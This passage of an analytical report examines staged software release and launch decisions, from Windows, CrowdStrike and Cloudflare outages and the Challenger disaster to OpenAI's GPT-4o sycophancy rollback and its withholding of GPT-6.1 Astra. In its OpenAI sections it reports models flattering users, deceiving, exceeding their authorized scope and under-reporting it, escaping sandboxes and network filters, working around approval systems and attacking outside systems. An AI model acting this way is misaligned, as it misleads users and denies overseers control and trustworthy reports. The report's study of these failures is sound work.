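
### A longer preview in 2019

Microsoft announced broader changes the following April in *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* (2019). The next major update, due in May, would spend longer in Release Preview. During that time, Microsoft, computer manufacturers and software companies would install it on their employees' machines. The update entered Release Preview on April 8. Microsoft released it on May 21 and cited good results from the longer preview in *How to get the Windows 10 May 2019 Update* (2019).

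| Release | Entered Release Preview | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 Update | April 20 | April 30 | 10 |
| October 2018 Update | October 2 | October 2 | 0 |
| October 2018 Update, corrected | October 9 | November 13 | 35 |
| May 2019 Update | April 8 | May 21 | 43 |

Microsoft also worked on finding serious problems that few people report. Windows Central pointed out that testers could exaggerate when filling in the severity field. Microsoft added software that grouped similar complaints and moved the most serious to the top, with particular attention to data loss. The company said this cut the time needed to detect a severe problem from days to hours.

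Microsoft also gave users more control. Since spring 2018, clicking "Check for updates" could start a major update, even if the person only wanted that month's security patches. From May 2019, major updates had their own button, "Download and install now". Users could also pause updates for up to 35 days, seven days at a time. Microsoft still installed a major update automatically when a computer's current version was about to lose support.

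Microsoft kept the Release Preview stage when it renamed its rings "channels" in 2020, and it now tells companies they can use the stage to check the next version of Windows "a few months" before the public gets it. On August 27, 2026, Microsoft released that year's major update, Windows 11 version 26H2, to the channel, ahead of a public release planned for later in the year (*Releasing Windows 11, version 26H2 to the Release Preview Channel*, 2026).

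## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: updates that bypassed staged release

In October 2018 Microsoft skipped a stage that its major updates usually went through. The security company CrowdStrike and the internet company Cloudflare also released their software in stages, but each sent smaller updates by a faster route that had no stages and reached customers everywhere within minutes or seconds. A CrowdStrike update sent this way caused a worldwide outage in July 2024, and Cloudflare updates sent this way caused two large outages in late 2025.

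### CrowdStrike's two routes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a product that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Its sensor, which runs on each computer, starts early when Windows boots and works partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor other programs. When an ordinary program fails, it usually closes, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

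CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update, which differed in how the company tested and released them:

| | Sensor software | Rapid content |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Program code, including templates for detecting types of activity | Settings that fill in those templates |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests | Automated validation, plus a stress test of each new template |
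| Order of release | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then all customers | All customers at once |
| Customer's control | Newest version, or one or two versions older | Little control over when or where it arrived |

Rapid content let CrowdStrike respond to new kinds of attack without changing the sensor. The company emphasized that this content was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That was true, but kernel software read the files, so a bad file could crash a computer just as bad code could. Customers who ran an older sensor as a precaution still received the file that caused the outage if their sensor was version 7.11 or later.

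Microsoft's certification program had the same gap. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program tests each new Windows sensor with the content files current at the time. It could not test files that CrowdStrike released months later.

### The twenty-first field

Version 7.11, released in February 2024, included a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20.

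Each field could contain a specific pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything. If the 21st field had a wildcard, the sensor didn't need to read the missing value. But if it had a specific pattern, the sensor tried to read that value, ran past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. On March 5 the template passed a stress test designed to match any possible value. CrowdStrike sent customers the first real settings for the template the same day and three more sets in April. All four sets also had the wildcard and worked as expected.

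On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. An automated validator had approved it after checking it against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, rather than the sensor, which supplied 20. Computers that received the file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant activity. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). About 99% of sensors were back online ten days later.

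CrowdStrike said it released the July settings because of the testing done before the template's first use in March, its trust in the validator, and "previous successful IPC Template Instance deployments" (the four earlier sets).

### Why the earlier successes were uninformative

The earlier successes were weak evidence that the next file would be safe, because the computers were all running the same four files and so were not independent tests of the next one. Four successful files are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% per file. If each file ran on 8.5 million computers without a crash, counting computers instead would give 34 million successes, and the rule of three would put the crash rate below about 1 in 11 million.

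Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the July file as another draw from the same population. By Bayes' rule, a success changes the odds that a fault exists as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(success if the fault exists) / P(success if it does not)

A file with a wildcard in the 21st field would work whether or not the sensor supplied a 21st value, so its success did not change the odds that the value was missing. A thousand more such files would not have changed them either. The successes did provide evidence about other possible faults, such as a template that slowed computers down, and this may have made the record seem more reassuring than it was.

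To fix the fault itself, CrowdStrike began checking the number of fields when it built the sensor, stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and added tests with a specific pattern in every field of every template. It also began testing every new set of settings, not just the first for each template, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

The company also introduced staged release for rapid content, starting with a small "canary" group and waiting between stages to collect data. Customers gained more control over when and where they received updates. Unlike the other fixes, staging can catch faults that nobody anticipated. A first stage of a few dozen ordinary computers would almost certainly have exposed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes. Microsoft needed thousands of testers to find the Windows fault that deleted files, because it affected only about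 1 installation in 10,000.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18

Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company releases new software first to its employees' traffic, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free service. Each team decides in advance which measurements will count as failure, and the release system automatically reverses an update that fails.

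Configuration changes, which alter the settings of software already running, did not go through these steps. They reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

The configuration file behind the November outage listed the traits a machine-learning model should examine to estimate whether a visitor is a person or an automated program. Cloudflare generated a new version of the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network because attackers change their tactics quickly.

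That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database that Cloudflare used to build the file. The query that produced the file did not specify which part of the database to use, so it began returning duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 traits, but the new file exceeded the limit of 200 in the software that handled web traffic, and the software failed. Visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours, and some services took longer to recover. Cloudflare (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

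The engineers had been changing the database permissions gradually, but this didn't contain the damage because any updated part of the database could produce a bad file, which then went to every server at once. Until the update had reached the whole database, good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This led the engineers to suspect an attack.

A company that releases one file every five minutes publishes more than 100,000 a year. Even if all of them had worked, that would have been little evidence of what would happen when the database began returning different results for the query.

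### Cloudflare's outage of December 5

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects data that visitors send to a site, and engineers wanted to raise the amount it could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change through the gradual system.

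During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it didn't affect customer traffic, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which did not release changes in stages.

Cloudflare's engineers turned off the tool with a "killswitch" that disables a firewall rule. They followed the standard procedure, which had worked several times before, but they had never applied the killswitch to a rule that runs a further set of rules. An older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed when it found none. The error had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

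Cloudflare's earlier uses of the killswitch, like CrowdStrike's wildcard files, had never reached the faulty line of code. However, CrowdStrike cited its earlier successes as a reason for going ahead. Cloudflare mentioned its earlier use of the killswitch, but the only reasons it gave for treating the change as harmless were that nobody needed the tool and that customers' traffic did not depend on it.

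Cloudflare gradually released the change that protected customers from attackers but instantly released the change to an internal tool, so urgency does not explain its choice of release method very well. The company later acknowledged that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Slower deployment would have had little downside in either outage. Automated checks detected both problems about three minutes after they began, so a ten-minute trial on a small share of servers would probably have caught them. That delay would hardly have mattered for the testing tool, but it would have left the file of traits two versions old, which might occasionally let a new attack through.

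### Feynman on past success

The physicist Richard Feynman analyzed the same mistake about past successes while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets.

Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's preflight reviews often accepted a risk because earlier shuttles had flown with it and returned. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

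The flight record was weak evidence for choosing between those estimates. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of 24 flights without one was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the probability was almost 100%. The 24 successes therefore favored the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, although the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

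The condition of the returning rockets was more informative. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned through a third of an O-ring's radius. An experiment had suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that the damage was "not something from which safety can be inferred". He compared it to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge still stands, but engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack shows that they do not understand what is happening.

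Feynman gave operating experience some weight. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. From this record, he guessed that there might be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 chance in 500 per engine per mission. Such experience is useful when it covers the conditions that matter and people count near failures as well as successes.

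Feynman also found clear cases of what this report calls redefinition. To certify a part of the main engine for a given running time, NASA had required two samples to run twice as long without failure. Under the aviation rules that NASA seemed to have adopted, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. When engineers found cracks in a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds rather than half that. NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that regular inspections might make the cracks safe, but he doubted that anyone knew whether they always grew slowly enough.

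### Vaughan on following the rules

Feynman showed why the evidence was weak, but not how so many experienced people came to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that question because she was looking for an organization that had broken its own rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find calculating managers who had ignored known dangers. Instead, the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure.

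Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that the supposed violations had complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the commission had taken "waiving" a requirement to mean recklessly ignoring it, but a waiver was a formal procedure.

Vaughan called what she found the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organization come to treat departures from its standards as normal. After each flight, engineers examined the O-rings, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Pressure to keep launching and poor communication also contributed. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, based on data from earlier flights. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle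 took off at 36°F.

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort before the next. His point was about what a success can prove. Vaughan denied that anyone had been playing Russian roulette, but she was objecting to the idea that people knowingly gambled. The two disagree less than they seem to, because someone can follow every rule and believe a flight is safe while relying on evidence that doesn't support that belief.

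In the journal article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan criticized the common view that organizations break rules because managers expect the benefits to exceed the penalties. She cited an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed evidence that people had carefully weighed the two. Tougher penalties may deter a manager who weighs them against the benefits, but they will do little if the people involved think they are acting properly.

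### How well the account fits the two companies

CrowdStrike fits Feynman's argument better than Vaughan's. The company treated earlier successes as evidence of safety, although they had not tested the condition that later caused the crash. Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance fits less well because NASA had seen damaged O-rings and grown used to them, whereas CrowdStrike had no crashes or warnings from the first four sets of settings.

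Cloudflare's December outage is closer to the pattern Vaughan described, because the company had just had a serious warning. It was already reviewing its global configuration system when engineers used that system to turn off the testing tool. But Cloudflare had not come to see the risk as acceptable. It had discussed its planned changes with hundreds of customers and had begun making them, but the standard procedure still allowed engineers to use the global system. Cloudflare announced a freeze on changes to its network only after the second outage.

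None of these outages involved erosion in the strict sense, because neither company had required such updates to be staged, so there was no requirement to weaken. CrowdStrike had followed its testing procedures for the new template, and Cloudflare's engineers had followed the procedure for the killswitch. The weakness was in the rules about which updates needed staging, which both companies had based on whether an update was code or configuration rather than on how much damage it could do.

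Companies have practical reasons to exempt some updates from gradual release. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* points out that gradual release takes a lot of work and slows development, while its benefits are invisible when it succeeds. The article argues that smaller companies often don't need gradual release for configuration. It also shows that the problem was not unique to Cloudflare, describing a Google Cloud outage in which Google had copied a faulty configuration worldwide within seconds.

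### Cloudflare's repairs in 2026

On December 19, 2025, Cloudflare announced a program called Code Orange, which took priority over all other work. Its main goal was to release configuration changes through the same gradual, monitored process as software. Cloudflare also wanted to keep its systems working when they received bad data and to give its engineers better access to emergency tools. The company aimed to complete the main changes by the end of March 2026.

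One of the changes made for the program caused another outage on February 20. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and that staff had been removing unwanted blocks by hand. Because this was risky, engineers wrote a task to automate it. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left part of the request blank, so the system returned every block and the task began deleting them all.

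The engineers had tested what happened when a customer removed a block, and those tests passed, but they had not tested a task that made changes by itself. As with CrowdStrike's wildcard files, the tests did not cover the part that failed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observes that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident.

The deletions happened gradually, which limited the damage. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate, the rest would have taken about two and a half more hours. But no automatic check was in place to stop the task when customers lost service, so this was not a staged release. Cloudflare restored the last blocks about five hours after the outage began.

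In a follow-up to its *Code Orange* plan, Cloudflare announced on May 1, a month after the target date, that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and reverses changes that cause problems. Engineers can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. If a server cannot read a new file, it should now keep using the last one that worked. Cloudflare also wrote mandatory engineering rules, and AI systems review code and flag possible violations for people to examine.

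Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented both 2025 outages from becoming global. The design supports that claim, since a bad file would now reach only a small share of traffic before the system reversed it. However, Cloudflare says only that changes go out gradually "in most cases", so some may still go out all at once. Cloudflare's online list of incident reports showed no later outage as of August 2026, but the list is weak evidence because it omits the February outage.

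## OpenAI's launch decisions from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

Unlike CrowdStrike, which sent its faulty file to every customer without trying it on a few first, OpenAI ran a small trial before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Users in the trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it despite some expert testers' doubts. Three days later the company began to withdraw it because it flattered people and encouraged them to act on impulse. In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice about GPT-6.1 Astra, a much more capable model, and decided not to release it.

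### Shrinking test periods

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before its release in March 2023. One tester later told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that also handles speech and images, in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests required by its new safety rules into a single week to meet the launch date, while OpenAI said that it had not cut corners. In a filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside experts had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true, because the experts used snapshots from different stages of training, and the week of tests came just before the launch.

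By April 2025, some testers had "just days" to examine o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes a Financial Times report in which people involved described the testing as less thorough and short of resources. METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time with only simple tools, and that it expected more effort would have brought out higher performance.

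OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it probably helps less with discoveries like those that took two months with GPT-4, because people first have to work out what to look for.

OpenAI had not promised to test every model for six months, so the shorter periods were not erosion in the strict sense. The company came closer to erosion with a test it had committed to run, in which a model is fine-tuned (trained further on specialized data) to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that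 no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

Some tests also used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice, since the public gets a different version, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The sources in the Financial Times report attributed the faster pace to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. They did not cite good early results as a reason for testing less.

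OpenAI later described its arrangements with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says it offers to pay testers regardless of what they find and gives some of them model versions with fewer safeguards. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The published terms include no minimum testing time, so OpenAI can decide how long each group gets.

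In 2026 OpenAI did add time for one model. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests. OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, 27 days later. Outside testers may have had less time than OpenAI did.

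### The checks before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI regularly changes models that people are already using. Between May 2024 and April 2025 it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Engineers often test many small changes separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model for release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the April update, describes four kinds of check:

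| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
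| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the checks before launch specifically measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please a user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for model behavior discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company did test for deception and false statements, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

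The expert testers didn't identify the problem as sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good figures against the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, and acknowledged possible risks to mental health.

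### How approval became the problem

To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first shows it a large collection of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and the training process scores them using several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The balance among the signals matters because an answer can score well on one and badly on another.

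The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them separately did not reveal their combined effect.

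The A/B test then measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Suppose that the old and new versions are equally good in 90% of conversations, so users prefer each half of the time. In the other 10%, the user has a mistaken belief or a bad plan, the new version agrees with it, and 70% of users prefer that answer. The overall share who prefer the new version is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52

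With 1,000 comparisons, a result of 52% is only about 1.3 standard errors above an even split and could easily be luck. With 10,000 it is 4 standard errors above, and with 100,000 almost 13. A larger test therefore makes the case for release more convincing, even when the model gives worse advice.

More data could correct the early results in PROWESS and AML12 if luck had inflated them. But the users in this example really do prefer the flattering answers, so a stricter stopping boundary would have made no difference. A longer test would have helped only if people had changed their minds after acting on bad advice, and even then their original ratings would have stayed the same. Usage figures could mislead in the same way, since someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot will probably use it more.

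Bayes' rule, which showed earlier why CrowdStrike's successful files were uninformative, also shows which of OpenAI's signals deserved more weight. Suppose that 10% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that users favor 90% of those and 80% of the sound ones. A good A/B result then raises the probability of serious sycophancy from 10% to 11%. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If their unease is otherwise unrelated to the users' ratings, it raises the probability from 11% to about 38%. These figures are invented, but the experts' unease would have been better evidence of sycophancy as long as sycophancy made experts more uneasy and users no less satisfied.

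OpenAI could have run a better test than either by asking the old and new versions of the model to judge 200 disputed claims twice, once for a user who supports the claim and once for a user who opposes it. If the old version changed its verdict on 15% of the claims and the new one on 30%, the gap would be more than three standard errors. This test needs no users, and it measures agreement directly instead of asking people who enjoyed being agreed with.

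The problem became obvious within two days of the full release because many more people were using the model, which produced more extreme examples. People could also share the model's answers, and an onlooker can notice flattery more easily than the person receiving it. OpenAI mentions user feedback and internal signals but does not explain which of them was decisive.

### A launch rule with a missing part

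OpenAI ran all four checks in full, but it had not stated in advance which results would permit the launch, an important part of a precommitted protocol. After the checks disagreed, the company chose to believe the favorable ones. OpenAI had no rule that the testers' doubts could block an update, so this was at most a borderline case of erosion.

There is unusually direct evidence that good results reassured the decision-makers, because OpenAI says the positive user signals were its reason and calls the decision wrong. In the Windows case, the evidence was a short tweet about an earlier testing ring. OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor. Either could still have played a part, but OpenAI's account gives no grounds for adding them to the explanation.

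Some critics had recently accused OpenAI of relaxing its standards on persuasion, a related risk. In April 2025 it downgraded that risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework, a *safety framework* that sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Keeping the old rule would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI applied its checks for severe risks to models that might advance the state of the art, and it considered the update a fairly subtle change to an existing model.

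After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process,
- treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch,
- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgments "even when metrics like A/B testing look good",
- let volunteers try some models before release, and
- announce even minor updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

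The third promise addressed the mistake most directly, because it let a tester's judgment outweigh a favorable average. But OpenAI did not publish a threshold or say how many testers would have to object, so a future decision would still depend on how seriously its managers took the objection.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI's most advanced models were *agents* that carried out long tasks using software and websites, without a person approving each step. OpenAI had planned to release the next of these, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model was expected to be considerably better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at finishing tasks without human help.

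On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested staying within its authorized scope and reporting what it had done.

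Those two faults make each other worse, because people often learn from an agent's own report that it has overstepped. If an agent exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and reports it 90% of the time, about two violations go unreported in 1,000 tasks. If it exceeds its authority in 4% of tasks and reports it only 70% of the time, the number rises sixfold, to 12. An agent that works better unsupervised could add to the danger, because people would give it longer tasks and check on it less often.

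OpenAI has not published full definitions of terms such as "scope" and "authorisation". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but had to infer what those two terms meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported it but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore know the direction of the two results, but not how far the model fell short.

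### Did the new rules make the difference?

In both decisions, OpenAI had a new version that seemed better in some ways and evidence that it behaved worse in others.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging signs | Good evaluations and user ratings | Expected gains in working without help |
| Warning signs | A few testers' unease | Worse results than its predecessor on two evaluations |
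| Type of release | Update that OpenAI expected to be subtle | New model planned for October |
| Recent incidents | None mentioned in OpenAI's account | Several, including a cyberattack by its own models |
| Available fallback | Previous version of GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Withheld |

The second decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promises well. Before those promises, tests for deception mostly did not block a launch. In 2026, a poor result on deception was one of the two stated reasons for withholding a model. OpenAI had also strengthened its rules that August. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Aligned behavior means that a model acts as people intend and accepts their oversight.

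OpenAI may have kept its 2025 promise when it made the 2026 decision, but it did not have to keep the hardest part, which was to act on testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra's measurements looked bad, so nobody had to defend a vague feeling against a favorable number.

The two cases differ most clearly in whether OpenAI had those measurements. It had introduced new alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra, including tests of whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and reported that Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This gave the company a recent standard of comparison when it tested GPT-6.1, while in 2025 it had nothing similar for sycophancy.

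OpenAI's formal safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, explains less about these decisions. Under it, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The framework sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as reaching the "critical" threshold for hacking, but the company still released it and limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The objection to GPT-6.1 concerned its behavior rather than its ability. In its August post, OpenAI itself had called for an approach that went beyond the current framework.

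#### A summer of incidents

OpenAI's models had also recently caused harm. In July 2026, some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. In its August post, OpenAI described pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

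Another failure occurred on September 20, eight days before OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, according to its incident report, quoted by IANS in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it had checked the repair.

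That pause concerned the security of OpenAI's own research systems and was separate from the decision not to release GPT-6.1. OpenAI described its repairs on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, and OpenAI strengthened its defenses before resuming training.

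The incidents and the new tests partly overlap as explanations. In July, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model that could learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around it. The company then developed new evaluations from the failures it had observed. Incidents like these could have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 both by making managers more cautious and by giving them better tests.

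#### Scrutiny and the cost of waiting

OpenAI also faced much more outside pressure in 2026. When o3 came out, OpenAI's safety commitments to the US and British governments were voluntary. By May 2026, the company was publishing a separate governance document to address a California law and a European code of practice. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face attack, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had also called for a slowdown.

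No source shows that this pressure caused the decision, and commercial pressure weighed against it. OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. Jackson also addresses the suspicion that OpenAI was using talk of danger to attract investors, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to such talk. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

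OpenAI had a working predecessor to rely on in both decisions, which made waiting easier. In the 2026 case, GPT-6 Astra had come out only 25 days earlier, so by waiting OpenAI gave up an improvement rather than its whole product. In April 2025, it could have kept the previous version of GPT-4o in place from the start with little loss, and it returned everyone to that version within days. The two decisions probably differed more in how much harm OpenAI expected. It thought the 2025 update was subtle, whereas by September 2026 it had seen what agents that exceed their instructions could do.

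### The predecessor as a standard

If a new model must do no worse than the previous one, nobody can quietly lower an agreed score. Microsoft similarly required its measures of Windows to be at least as good as those for the previous release. OpenAI has not published its "bar", so it is unclear whether the bar was a comparison of this kind.

Such a rule can still let standards fall slowly if it treats small declines as noise. If each of ten successive models breaks its instructions 5% more often than the one before, the last will break them about 63% more often than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A limit that stays the same for every model prevents this.

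The rule also depends on how good the predecessor was, and the evidence about GPT-6 Astra conflicts. OpenAI found that it respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on the basis of a simulation that used more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. But on the day OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (quoted in Jackson). The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

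Both results may be accurate, because ordinary coding tasks give an agent fewer reasons to attack anyone than a simulated hacking exercise does. The institute also noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes its behavior harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the attacks concerning because the model was not certain of this and also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had relied on its own tests when it released GPT-6 Astra, 25 days before the institute published these findings. A successor that only matched GPT-6 Astra would have met a weaker standard than OpenAI's figures suggested.

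OpenAI said that it would keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and improve the behavior of later versions. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the underlying cause. OpenAI had trained a 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' approval and then taken their approval as evidence that the update was good. It would risk the same mistake if it trained the next model on its tests of scope and honesty and then relied on those tests to approve the launch. To avoid this, it would need tests of the same behavior that it had not used in training.

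## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: changing the tests and the thresholds

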